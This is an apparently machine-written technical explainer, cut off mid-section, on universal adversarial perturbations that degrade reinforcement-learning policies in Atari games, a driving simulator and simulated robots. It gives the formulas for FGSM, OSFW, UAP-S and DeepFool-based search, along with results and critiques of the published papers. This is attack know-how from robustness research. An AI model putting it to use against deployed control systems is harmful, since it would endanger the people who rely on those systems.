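# Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Reinforcement Learning Policies

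## How a trained policy reads its inputs and how they can be altered

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small pattern that an attacker computes in advance and adds, unchanged, to every input of a trained neural network to make it give wrong outputs. The idea comes from image classification, but it also applies to programs that choose actions. A program that plays a video game or moves a robot receives a stream of images or sensor readings, and adding the same pattern to each one can make the program act badly from start to finish. The harm depends on what input the program receives and how much of it the attacker can alter.

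### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an input from its environment, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Most of the experiments on universal perturbations use Atari 2600 games, where the actions are the legal joystick moves and the reward is the change in the game score. The policy is the function that turns the agent's input into an action, or into a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network.

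The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, which for Atari usually means one game. During training, a discount factor γ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the return from step t onward is r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …. Researchers normally drop the discount when they test a finished agent and report the plain score. In Pong, that score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 if the agent loses every point to 21 if it wins every point.

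Three training algorithms come up again and again:

- DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimates for each action the return that would follow it (the Q-value), and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which outputs action probabilities, alongside a critic, which estimates how good a state is, and shifts the actor towards actions that beat the critic's estimate.
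- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also adjusts the policy directly, but clips its training objective so that an update gains nothing by moving the policy far from the previous one, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains.

The attacks come after all this. The weights are frozen, and the attacker changes only what goes into the network.

### From the screen to the network

An Atari emulator produces 60 colour frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels and fed the network the last four together, because many different situations in a game look identical in a single frame. One frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. Their agent chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, which saves a lot of computation. It therefore made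 15 decisions a second, each based on 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. In Space Invaders they used every third frame instead, because the blinking lasers disappeared from the agent's input when it saw only every fourth.

This recipe has changed little since. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a version in which the agent takes the pixel-by-pixel maximum of the two latest raw frames, and the stack of four covers 16 raw frames, or about a quarter of a second. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses grey 84 by 84 frames, an action repeat of four and a stack of four. The older attack results therefore come from an input format that researchers still use.

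An observation is what arrives from the environment at one moment, here a single processed frame. The state is the full input to the policy, here the stack of four. (Reinforcement learning theory often reserves "state" for the true condition of the environment, but the papers on attacking Atari agents mostly mean the stack.) Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) put the difference into a formula in *CopyCAT*:

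s_t = f(o_t, o_1, …, o_{t−1})

Here o_t is the newest observation and f is the agent's routine for building its input. The other three frames are already in the agent's memory, so an attacker who controls the camera feed can alter only o_t. Altering the whole stack requires write access to the agent's memory, which Hussenot and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for a realistic attack. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that an attacker with that much access could overwrite the memory and would not need subtle perturbations.

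The distinction also limits what a pattern can look like. An attacker who adds the same 84 by 84 pattern to every incoming frame will have it in the whole stack after four decisions, without altering the agent's memory. If the attack instead uses a different pattern for each of the four places in the stack, a frame needs a new pattern at every decision, because it moves back one place each time. The attacker then has to rewrite stored frames, unless the agent builds each state from fresh frames that it never reuses. Tekgul and Marchal therefore classify attacks by whether the pattern depends on the state and whether it depends on a frame's place within the state.

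### How large a change

The attacker's usual limit is the perturbation bound ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any single input value. A perturbation r must therefore satisfy ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 0.01 lets each pixel change by about 2.5 of 255 grey levels. Some papers keep the 0 to 255 scale, where a bound of 10 is equivalent to about 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale.

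Ordinary 8-bit images discard any detail finer than 1/255 of their range, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding to whole grey levels removes it. To use a perturbation this small, an attacker must be able to alter the decimal numbers that enter the network.

### One gradient step per decision

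Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the standard quick attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Their argument starts from a linear function with n inputs whose weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε·m·n. No single input changes by more than ε, yet the shift grows with the number of inputs. For a stack of 28,224 values and a bound of 0.01, it comes to about 282 times the average weight. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss standing in for the weights:

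r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss used in training. One backward pass through the network gives r.

A policy has no correct label to plug in. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the action a* that the policy itself ranks highest, on the assumption that a trained policy mostly acts well. The loss becomes −log π(a*|s), where π(a*|s) is the probability that the policy gives to a* in state s, and the perturbation becomes

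r(s) = ε · sign(∇ₛ[−log π(a*|s)])

Adding r(s) to the state lowers the probability of a*. DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the action, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into smooth probabilities, but only while computing the perturbation. They computed a new r(s) at every step from the full stack of four frames.

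They trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, A3C (an asynchronous version of A2C) and TRPO (PPO's predecessor), kept up to three of the best policies for each combination and averaged the score over ten games. Every combination was vulnerable, and DQN agents were usually the most affected. In many cases, a perturbation bounded by 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Rounding would erase a perturbation that small, so the result is better evidence of how fragile the networks are than of what someone could do to a real camera.

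Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change instead of the change per pixel. If the limit averages 0.001 per input value, an attacker can flip about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. In one Pong example, the best perturbation within the limit drew a fake ball below the real one. For the same ε, limiting the total change allowed more damage than limiting the change per pixel, though a person watching the screen could notice the perturbation. Hussenot and colleagues use the per-pixel limit for their precomputed patterns, as do Tekgul and Marchal.

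The direction of a perturbation matters a great deal. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with FGSM on an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely hurt the agent, and severe damage required noise of 0.05. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels.

The same paper gives an early hint that one perturbation can work on more than one state. With the bound at 0.001, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine. This attack worked as well as one that recomputed the perturbation for every frame, while perturbing only every tenth frame had a weak effect. Frames this close together look much alike, so the result falls far short of showing that one perturbation can work for a whole game.

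### One pattern for every input

For image classifiers the stronger claim was already in print. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single r that satisfies two conditions:

‖r‖ ≤ ε

P( k(x + r) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the class the network predicts for image x, the probability is over natural images, and 1 − δ is the fooling rate the attacker demands. The definition compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the true label, so an image whose prediction changes from a wrong label to the right one counts as fooled.

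They computed their patterns from 10,000 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fooling rate ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

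The definition of a universal adversarial perturbation also applies to a policy, with states in place of images and the chosen action in place of the class. The fooling rate is then the share of states in which the perturbation changes the action. An attacker can use a recorded episode to search for a perturbation with a high fooling rate, although two things are harder than with an image classifier.

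An attack can change a policy's action without making it lose a point. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and stay), so some changes of action have no effect. Others happen while the ball is at the far end of the screen and may not affect the score. A high fooling rate is therefore a reason to expect a low return, but researchers also have to measure the return.

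The other difficulty is that an agent's actions, unlike an image classifier's outputs, affect which inputs it receives next. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out that a perturbed observation does not change the game, and affects the future only if it changes the agent's action at that step. If it does, the next state also changes, and the agent can reach situations that the recorded episode does not contain. Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their attack, and report that their patterns kept working on observations outside the recorded data.

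### What the perturbation may depend on

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) catalogues attacks on an agent's actions, its rewards and the model itself, as well as on its inputs. In all the input attacks described so far, the policy acts at step t on s_t + r_t instead of s_t, with ‖r_t‖∞ ≤ ε. The attacks differ in how much r_t may vary.

| Attack | Perturbation at step t | Work left for the attacker during play |
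|---|---|---|
| Per-step perturbation | r_t = g(s_t), where g is any function of the state | Compute a new pattern for each state |
| Small precomputed set | r_t = one of δ_1, …, δ_K, picked according to s_t | Pick a stored pattern and add it |
| Universal perturbation | r_t = r | Add the same pattern every time |

FGSM is one choice of g. Hussenot and colleagues use a precomputed set with one pattern, called an action mask, for each action the victim can take. The set is small, since the seven games in the first DQN experiments had between 4 and 18 valid actions. They apply each mask only to the newest observation, so r_t is zero on the three older frames at that moment.

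An attack can compute a new perturbation at each step, choose one from a precomputed set based on the state, or apply a single universal perturbation throughout. Each of the last two is a special case of the one before it. With the same bound and the same access, the best possible per-step attack is therefore at least as strong as the best set, and the best set is at least as strong as the best universal perturbation. Real attacks are seldom the best possible (FGSM takes one rough gradient step), so the size of the gap has to be measured experimentally.

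Attacks also differ in their aim. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries only to stop the agent from taking its highest-ranked action, a*. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the agent take a particular action b. FGSM needs only a small change for this. The attacker replaces a* with b and steps down the loss instead of up, which gives r(s) = −ε · sign(∇ₛ[−log π(b|s)]). Hussenot and colleagues target a whole policy, so that the victim copies, step by step, what some other trained agent would do. A single constant pattern cannot do this, because a pattern that reliably forces one action forces it in every state. The attacker needs a set of patterns to choose from.

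Computing any of the gradients above requires the victim's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. This is separate from access to the agent's memory. In the attacks of both Hussenot and colleagues and Tekgul and Marchal, the attacker can read the network but cannot write to it. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but can train a substitute policy and hope that perturbations computed on it also work on the victim. Huang and colleagues tested this approach for per-step attacks with one attacker who knew the game, the training algorithm and the network's architecture but not its random starting weights, and another who also did not know the training algorithm. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games even the less informed attacker lowered the score substantially.

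Universal patterns for image classifiers also transfer between networks. A pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network, VGG-19, fooled each of the five others on more than 53% of images. Transfer between policies may be harder, because two agents trained on the same game each gather their own experience, whereas those classifiers all learned from the same photographs. Huang and colleagues caution that the two agents may rely on quite different features of the screen.

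## Averaging gradients over the first frames of an episode

Kos and Song reused one FGSM perturbation for nine frames at a time. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stretched the idea to a whole episode. Their attacker leaves the first k frames alone but computes the loss gradient for each of them, averages the k gradients, takes the sign of the average and scales it to the perturbation bound. The attacker then adds the result to every later frame:

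r = ε · sign( (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₛ[−log π(a*|sᵢ)] ), with i running from 1 to k

They call this an online sequential attack because the attacker computes the perturbation during the episode it disrupts. Tekgul and Marchal shortened the label of the white-box version, obs-seq-fgsm-wb, to OSFW.

### Why similar frames matter

The linear argument behind FGSM also applies to several frames. For a small perturbation r, the loss in state sᵢ rises by about gᵢ·r, where gᵢ is the gradient in that state. The average rise over k states is therefore about ḡ·r, where ḡ is the average gradient. Within the bound, r = ε·sign(ḡ) maximizes ḡ·r, giving a value of ε·‖ḡ‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute values in ḡ.

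An attacker who perturbed each of the k frames separately would raise the loss by an average of ε times the mean of ‖gᵢ‖₁. This is at least as large as the average rise from one perturbation shared by all k frames, and the two rises are equal only if the gradients never have opposite signs at the same pixel. If brightening a pixel raises the loss in one frame and lowers it by the same amount in another, a shared change to that pixel doesn't raise the average loss over those two frames.

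The first k frames have to resemble each other, or the averaged gradient will be weak. The later frames also have to resemble the first k, or the perturbation will not work on them. Pan and colleagues hypothesized that a perturbation computed on a few frames would work on others that are similar and close in time. Applying the perturbation to the rest of the episode assumes more than this, because frame 500 is not close in time to frame 10. The assumption is more plausible in a game where the background and layout stay the same.

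The formula also does not measure how many actions change. A few frames with very large gradients can dominate the average, and the loss can rise in a frame without changing the policy's action.

### Choosing frames when gradients are expensive

An attacker who cannot read the victim's weights can still estimate a gradient by querying the network. Pan and colleagues measure the loss with one pixel raised by a small amount δ and again with it lowered by δ, then divide the difference by 2δ. Repeating this for every pixel of an 84 by 84 image takes 14,112 queries. The loss in this version measures how far the policy is from choosing the action with the lowest Q-value, so reducing the loss pushes the victim towards that action.

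One of two ways to reduce the number of queries is to estimate the gradient for only some of the pixels. The attacker starts with a random sample of pixels, keeps those with large gradients, tests their neighbours and repeats. This relies on large gradients lying close together in the image. At a perturbation bound of 0.05, ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image and a hundred rounds took about 5,930.

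The other is to average over fewer frames. Lin, Hong and colleagues had already pointed out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) that an attack does more damage at some moments than at others. Kos and Song also found that perturbing only the frames in which the agent's value estimate was above a threshold, about 120 per episode, did far more damage than perturbing about 125 evenly spaced frames.

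Pan and colleagues rank frames by how much the Q-values of the available actions differ:

Var(Q(s)) = 1/(|A| − 1) · Σₐ (Q(s,a) − Q̄(s))²

Here |A| is the number of actions and Q̄(s) is their average Q-value in state s. A wrong choice can lower the return much more when the actions' Q-values differ widely than when they are nearly equal. If the attacker disturbs only step m and makes the agent take action â instead of its best action a, the expected return from the start of the episode falls by γᵐ·[Q(s_m,a) − Q(s_m,â)]. From this, Pan and colleagues derive the corollary that attacking a state with a higher variance lowers the expected return at least as much as attacking one with a lower variance.

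The proof assumes that the state with the higher variance also has the larger gap between the best action and the forced one. The corollary doesn't state this assumption, and it need not hold. For example, four actions with values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.33, while four with values of 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have a variance of 0.24, yet switching from the best action to the worst loses more value in the second state. If the state with the higher variance comes later in the episode, the proof needs a second unstated assumption, that discounting does not outweigh the larger gap.

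More importantly, the corollary covers attacks on one state at a time, whereas OSFW computes a perturbation from the selected frames and applies it to different ones. Gradients from high-variance frames may point in a direction that also works at other critical moments, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

### Results in a driving simulator

Pan and colleagues ran their most thorough test in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with a DQN agent that chose among nine combinations of steering, accelerating and braking. Over the first 500 frames, the agent collected a reward of 571.4 without an attack and 5.8 when FGSM computed a new perturbation for every frame with a bound of 0.05. That bound is about 13 of 255 grey levels, five to ten times what they allowed in Atari games. The table gives the reward for perturbations that stayed fixed after frame k, at the same bound.

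| Source of the fixed perturbation | k = 10 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 581.74 | 604.18 |
| True gradients, all k frames (OSFW) | 8.57 | 22.62 |
| Estimated gradients, all k frames | 9.40 | 27.41 |
| Estimated gradients, the 20% of frames with the highest variance | 400.82 | 30.27 |
| Estimated gradients, the 20% of frames with the lowest variance | 571.63 | 302.52 |

A single perturbation computed from ten frames did almost as much damage as a new one for every frame, while random noise of the same size did none. The attacker did not need the network's weights. Using gradients estimated over ten frames reduced the agent's score to 9.40, compared with 45.2 for per-frame FGSM computed on a substitute network.

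The car earned some of the reward in the table before the attack began, because the first k frames are clean. The undisturbed car averaged about 1.14 points per frame, or about 11 points in 10 frames and 69 in 60, which is more than the OSFW totals of 8.57 and 22.62. Either the car earned less than its average at the start, perhaps because it had to pick up speed, or it later lost points through collisions, which the reward penalises. At both values of k, it may have earned almost nothing once the perturbation was on. The higher total at k = 60 therefore doesn't show that the 60-frame perturbation was weaker, since the car had 50 more clean frames. The comparison with per-frame FGSM also slightly favours FGSM, which had no clean frames.

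The comparison between high-variance and low-variance frames does not have this problem, since both versions start at the same frame. High-variance frames were clearly more effective. At k = 60, the twelve frames with the highest variance left 30.27, nearly matching all sixty, while the twelve with the lowest variance left 302.52. At k = 10, where 20% is only two frames, the two with the highest variance left 400.82 and the two with the lowest had no effect.

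This supports the ranking, but the results from using all of the first ten frames weaken the case for selecting frames. Using all ten left 9.40, took fewer gradient estimates than the twelve selected frames, and let the attack start 50 frames earlier. In TORCS, selection was a good way to reduce a long sample, but taking a short sample worked better. With the bound doubled to 0.1, the best two frames of ten still left 386.61, against 8.47 for all ten.

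A fixed perturbation also needed better gradient estimates than a per-frame one. With forty rounds of pixel sampling, the per-frame attack left a reward of 43.2, but the fixed perturbation from twelve selected frames left 334.4. Increasing the sampling to a hundred rounds brought this down to 28.7. Even a hundred rounds on twelve frames take about 71,000 queries for the whole episode, whereas estimating the full gradient in each of 500 frames takes about 7 million.

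### Pong, Enduro and two simulated robots

Pan and colleagues ran the attack that needs less computation on four more agents: DQN agents for Pong and for Enduro, an Atari racing game, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) controllers for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. DDPG is an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint forces. The last column of the table shows results for an attack that combines a fixed perturbation with estimated gradients, using a hundred rounds of pixel sampling on the twelve highest-variance frames of the first sixty.

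| Environment | Bound | No attack | FGSM at every step | Estimated gradients at every step | Fixed perturbation, estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8257.1 | 3447.6 | 6173.8 | 8263.6 |
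| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8257.1 | 980.1 | 1273.6 | 1498.4 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3061.4 | 1703.0 | 1731.2 | 1843.5 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3061.4 | 1687.2 | 1711.3 | 1718.8 |

The last column is worse for the attacker than per-step FGSM in every row, but it's hard to say how much of that comes from keeping the perturbation fixed. The attacker also uses rough gradients and waits sixty frames before starting. The table has no column for OSFW with true gradients, which would have shown how much the rough gradients matter.

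A rough estimate of the late start's effect assumes that per-step FGSM also started after frame 60 and that reward built up evenly over time. At a bound of 0.01, total rewards under per-step FGSM would then be about −12 in Pong, 7 in Enduro, 1,420 in HalfCheetah and 1,770 in Hopper. The estimates for the two robots assume 1,000 steps instead of 500, because their clean rewards match the totals that Pan and colleagues list for full 1,000-step episodes. Under the fixed perturbation, the rewards were −9, 11, 1,498 and 1,719. The late start is therefore enough to explain all or nearly all of the gap between the two attacks for the robots, and about half of it in the Atari games.

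At 0.005, the late start explains much less. In HalfCheetah, the fixed perturbation had no effect, although per-step FGSM more than halved the reward. Poor gradient estimates are probably part of the reason, since per-step FGSM left a reward of 6,173.8 with estimated gradients and 3,447.6 with true ones. In Enduro, per-step FGSM worked as well with estimated gradients as with true ones, yet the fixed perturbation left the agent 27 of its 43 points. That gap must come from either reusing the perturbation or sampling fewer pixels and frames.

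The right number of frames also varied from game to game. In the 2019 draft of *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ten frames were enough for a strong attack in Pong, but in Enduro 160 frames worked better than 10 or 60. An attacker would need to know the right number beforehand or try several. 500 frames are also least informative in Enduro, where the undisturbed agent's full episode lasted 16,634 steps and the scenery changes along the way, with snow, fog and night. A perturbation computed on the opening frames may not stay effective for the whole episode.

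### Using a recorded episode instead

In OSFW, the attacker computes a new perturbation in every episode, so it is not quite universal. Tekgul and Marchal object that the attacker has to halt the game for this computation, which takes several seconds in Pong. They also found that the attack's effect varied widely against an A2C agent in Breakout and a PPO agent in Freeway. They attributed the variation in Breakout to the agent behaving differently from one episode to the next, and concluded that in Freeway the first frames held too little information about the rest of the episode.

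Their variant, OSFW(U), moves the computation to before the game. The attacker copies the victim's network, records one episode and averages the gradients over the first k states of the recording:

r = ε · sign( (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₛᵢ[−log Q_adv(sᵢ, â)] ), with i running from 0 to k − 1

Q_adv is the copied network and â is the action it chooses in state sᵢ. Q-values can be negative, so the logarithm makes sense only after a softmax, as in Huang and colleagues' attack. All of the first k states count equally, rather than being selected by variance. The attacker can start adding r at the first frame of any later episode. As with OSFW, the pattern differs between the four positions in the stack, so what is added to a frame depends on its position but not on the state.

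Working from a recording did not weaken the attack. Tekgul and Marchal tested both versions on DQN agents at a bound of 0.01, averaging over ten games. In Pong, where the undisturbed agent scored 21, OSFW lowered the average score to −20.0 (standard deviation 3.0), and OSFW(U) lowered the score to −21.0 in every game. In Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 2.0 with OSFW and to 0.5 with OSFW(U). OSFW(U) may have done slightly better only because it leaves no clean frames at the start.

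Atari games suit this method, however. Tekgul and Marchal point out that episodes of the same game differ little and that future states are predictable, so a recording resembles what the agent will see next. To test the method without that similarity, they used OSFW(U) against VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with a bound of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The fooling rate was at most 30%, compared with the 78% they cite at the same bound for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' iterative search, which goes through the training images one by one and corrects the perturbation whenever it fails to fool the network. They conclude that iterative search should also mislead policies more than OSFW(U) in complex, less predictable environments.

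The result fits the cancellation argument, since gradients from unrelated photographs often point in conflicting directions. But ImageNet is an extreme case, because its pictures have no continuity. A robot's camera feed probably lies somewhere between Pong and ImageNet, because a room or a road changes gradually as the robot moves. Pan and colleagues had some success against a robot with a printed patch computed by the sequential method, though it worked less reliably than the perturbations in their simulators.

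## Searching a recorded episode for one perturbation that changes most actions

OSFW(U) averages gradients from a recording without checking whether the resulting pattern changes any actions. Tekgul and Marchal also designed two attacks, UAP-S and UAP-O, that test the pattern on the recorded states as they build it. Both use the iterative search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with states instead of photographs, and adjust the pattern at each state where the policy still picks its usual action. UAP-S (state-agnostic) uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames in the stack, while UAP-O (observation-agnostic) uses one pattern for all four.

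### What the attacker records and copies

As in OSFW(U), the attacker records one episode and copies the network that estimates values, which for a DQN agent is the Q-network. Tekgul and Marchal assume that the attacker can't reset the environment or return to an earlier state. The search can still run because it only computes what the copied network would output for altered versions of the saved states.

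For A2C and PPO agents, the attacker copies the critic. Tekgul and Marchal write that the attacker can then obtain Q(s,a) by evaluating the critic for each action. That works if the critic has a separate output for every action, but the usual critic in these algorithms takes only the state as input and outputs one number. To get action values from such a critic, the attacker would have to compute Q(s,a) = reward + γ·V(s′), but the recording contains the next state s′ only for the action the victim took. The actor's action probabilities would be a simpler substitute, and an attacker with white-box access can read them.

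### Keeping the critical states

Next, the attacker discards the states in which the choice of action seems to matter little. A state stays in the recording if

Var_a[softmax(Q(s,a))] ≥ β

where the variance is over the available actions and β is the average of this variance over all recorded states. With two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9, the softmax gives 0.525 and 0.475, and the variance is close to zero. With values of 3 and 0, it gives 0.953 and 0.047, and the variance is about 0.2. Tekgul and Marchal adapted this filter from the work of Lin, Hong and colleagues on choosing when to attack.

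Pan and colleagues ranked frames by the variance of the raw Q-values, which has no upper limit. The variance after softmax levels off once one action has nearly all the weight, so a few states with very large gaps between Q-values can't dominate the average. The share of states that pass still depends on the recording. If nine states have a variance of 0.01 and a tenth has 0.11, the average is 0.02 and only the tenth passes.

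The filter also tends to make the search harder. In high-variance states, one action often scores far above the rest, and changing the policy's choice there usually takes a larger perturbation. Tekgul and Marchal accept this because they want the perturbation to work where a wrong action can affect the course of the episode. The fooling rate that stops the search is measured only on the states the filter keeps, not on discarded states or states from other episodes.

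### The smallest push across a boundary

The corrections come from DeepFool, a 2016 method for finding a small perturbation that changes a network's decision on a single input. A decision boundary is the set of inputs where two actions have equal Q-values. DeepFool treats each boundary as flat near the current input and moves the input straight towards the nearest one.

Let s* be the recorded state with the pattern so far added to it, a the action the policy chooses there, and b any other action. DeepFool computes

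lead_b = Q(s*,a) − Q(s*,b)

w_b = ∇Q(s*,b) − ∇Q(s*,a)

push_b = (lead_b / ‖w_b‖₂²) · w_b

The vector w_b is perpendicular to the boundary (its "normal") and points in the direction where action b gains on action a fastest. The length of the push is lead_b / ‖w_b‖₂, which is the distance to the boundary if the boundary is flat. DeepFool chooses the action b with the shortest push. Real boundaries curve, so it recomputes the push from the new point and repeats until the action changes. A push that ended exactly on the boundary would leave the two actions tied, so DeepFool adds a slight overshoot to cross it.

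The whole search runs as follows:

1. Start with r = 0.
2. Take the next state s in the filtered recording. If the policy already chooses a different action for s + r than for s, go on to the next state.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest Δr for which s + r + Δr produces a different action.
4. Add Δr to r and clip every value of the sum to the range from −ε to ε.
5. After the last state, compute the fooling rate over the filtered recording. Stop if it has reached 95% or the number of passes has reached its limit. Otherwise, start another pass from the current r.

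The published pseudocode has an error in the fourth step. Tekgul and Marchal print it as

r ← sign(min(abs(r + Δr), ε))

The minimum of two non-negative numbers is never negative, so its sign can only be 0 or 1. A value of 1 would turn a black pixel white, which is a hundred times more than a bound of 0.01 allows. The patterns they show for that bound have values from −0.01 to 0.01, so they evidently meant

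r ← sign(r + Δr) · min(|r + Δr|, ε)

This sets any value beyond the bound to the bound and leaves the others alone.

States with steep gradients don't dominate this search as they can dominate the average in OSFW. For the same gap between the scores of the chosen action and an alternative, DeepFool makes a smaller change to the state when the gradient is steeper. Only states whose action has not yet changed add to the perturbation.

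DeepFool also measures the size of a push by its Euclidean length, while the attack's limit applies to each pixel separately. A DeepFool push is proportional to w_b, so pixels with little influence hardly change, whereas FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. Tekgul and Marchal compared images of the patterns at a bound of 0.01 and found that the ones from UAP-S and UAP-O were smaller than those from FGSM, OSFW and OSFW(U), with UAP-S the smallest in Pong. They conclude that people are less likely to notice the UAP-S and UAP-O patterns.

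However, part of such a pattern may not survive in a real video feed. Tekgul and Marchal add their patterns after the agent has converted the frame to greyscale and shrunk it, when the pixel values are already decimals. If the attacker had to store the altered frame as an 8-bit image, rounding would erase every change smaller than half a grey level, which is about 0.002, or a fifth of the 0.01 bound. The UAP patterns have more of these small changes than the FGSM pattern does.

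### Two actions and four states

An example shows how the corrections add up and can undo one another. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the policy chooses between two actions. The Q-value of action 1 minus that of action 2 is 2x − y, so the policy picks action 1 when this difference is positive and action 2 when it is negative. The bound is 0.1, and the filtered recording contains four states, with differences of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and −0.2.

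The direction that favours action 2 is (−2, 1), whose squared length is 5. DeepFool therefore brings a difference d to zero by adding (d/5) · (−2, 1). The table shows one pass through the four states and omits the overshoot.

| Original difference | Difference with the pattern so far | Push | Pattern after clipping | Change to every difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (−0.04, 0.02) | (−0.04, 0.02) | −0.10 |
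| 0.25 | 0.15 | (−0.06, 0.03) | (−0.10, 0.05) | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | (−0.10, 0.05) | (−0.10, 0.10) | −0.30 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | (0.20, −0.10) | (0.10, 0.00) | +0.20 |

The third push would take the pattern to (−0.20, 0.10), and clipping brings the first value back to −0.10. The pattern now lowers every difference by 0.3. This changes the action in the first two states, whose differences are −0.2 and −0.05, but not in the third, whose difference is still positive at 0.2. DeepFool computes each push without applying the bound, so the state that the push was meant to change can keep its old action after clipping.

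At this point, two of the four actions have changed. But the policy already chose action 2 in the fourth state, and the pattern has only moved that state further from the boundary. Its action is unchanged, so the search pushes the other way. The pass ends with a pattern of (0.10, 0.00), which raises every difference by 0.2. With the overshoot, this is just enough to change the fourth action, but it restores the first two. The fooling rate therefore falls from 50% before the fourth state to 25% at the end of the pass.

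Further passes don't help. Each one starts from (0.10, 0.00), reaches (−0.10, 0.10) after the third state and returns to (0.10, 0.00) after the fourth. The search runs until the limit on passes, then returns the worse pattern. If the state with −0.2 comes first in the recording, every pass ends at (−0.10, 0.10) instead, which changes two actions. The pseudocode doesn't specify an order or keep the best pattern found. An attacker could easily fix this by checking the fooling rate after each correction and saving the pattern whenever the rate improves.

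Even the best pattern could change only two of these four actions, so a 95% target is impossible here. No pattern within the bound can move a difference by more than 0.3, which is too little to change the action in the state with 0.5. The state with −0.2 needs a change in the opposite direction from the other three. An attacker has more options against an Atari policy, which has 28,224 input values and often more than two actions. One pattern may be able to push states where the policy would choose different actions towards the same third action.

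The example also shows how the critical-state filter can make the task harder. The softmax variances of the four states are about 0.0006, 0.0039, 0.0150 and 0.0025, with an average of 0.0055. If the recording contained only these four states, the filter would keep only the one with a difference of 0.5, whose action no allowed pattern can change. All four would pass only if they came from a longer recording in which the two actions are nearly tied in most states.

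### When a changed action does no harm

DeepFool moves a state toward the nearest decision boundary, regardless of which action lies on the other side, so the new action may be almost as good as the original one. For example, two of the six actions in Pong move the paddle up. Their Q-values should be close, so the boundary between them may be very near. The filter doesn't exclude such a state. If the softmax gives 0.5 to each upward move and almost nothing to the other four actions, the variance is about 0.056, or 40% of the highest possible value with six actions. The search could swap one upward move for the other and count the state as fooled.

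Tekgul and Marchal caution in their conference slides that a single successful perturbation might not affect the task. At a bound of 0.01, however, both attacks made a DQN agent lose almost every point in Pong, so the perturbations did more than swap equivalent moves. The search doesn't specifically select for harmful mistakes. An attacker who wanted them could restrict DeepFool to boundaries with actions whose Q-values are much lower, though reaching those boundaries would usually take larger changes to the input.

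### One pattern for each frame or one for all four

UAP-S treats the stack of four frames as a single input and lets the search set all 28,224 values independently. The result is four different 84 by 84 patterns, one for each place in the stack. UAP-O requires the four patterns to be identical, which leaves 7,056 values to choose. It looks for the shared pattern r̃ closest to the unrestricted one:

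minimise ‖r − r̃‖₂², with r̃ the same in every frame and ‖r̃‖∞ ≤ ε

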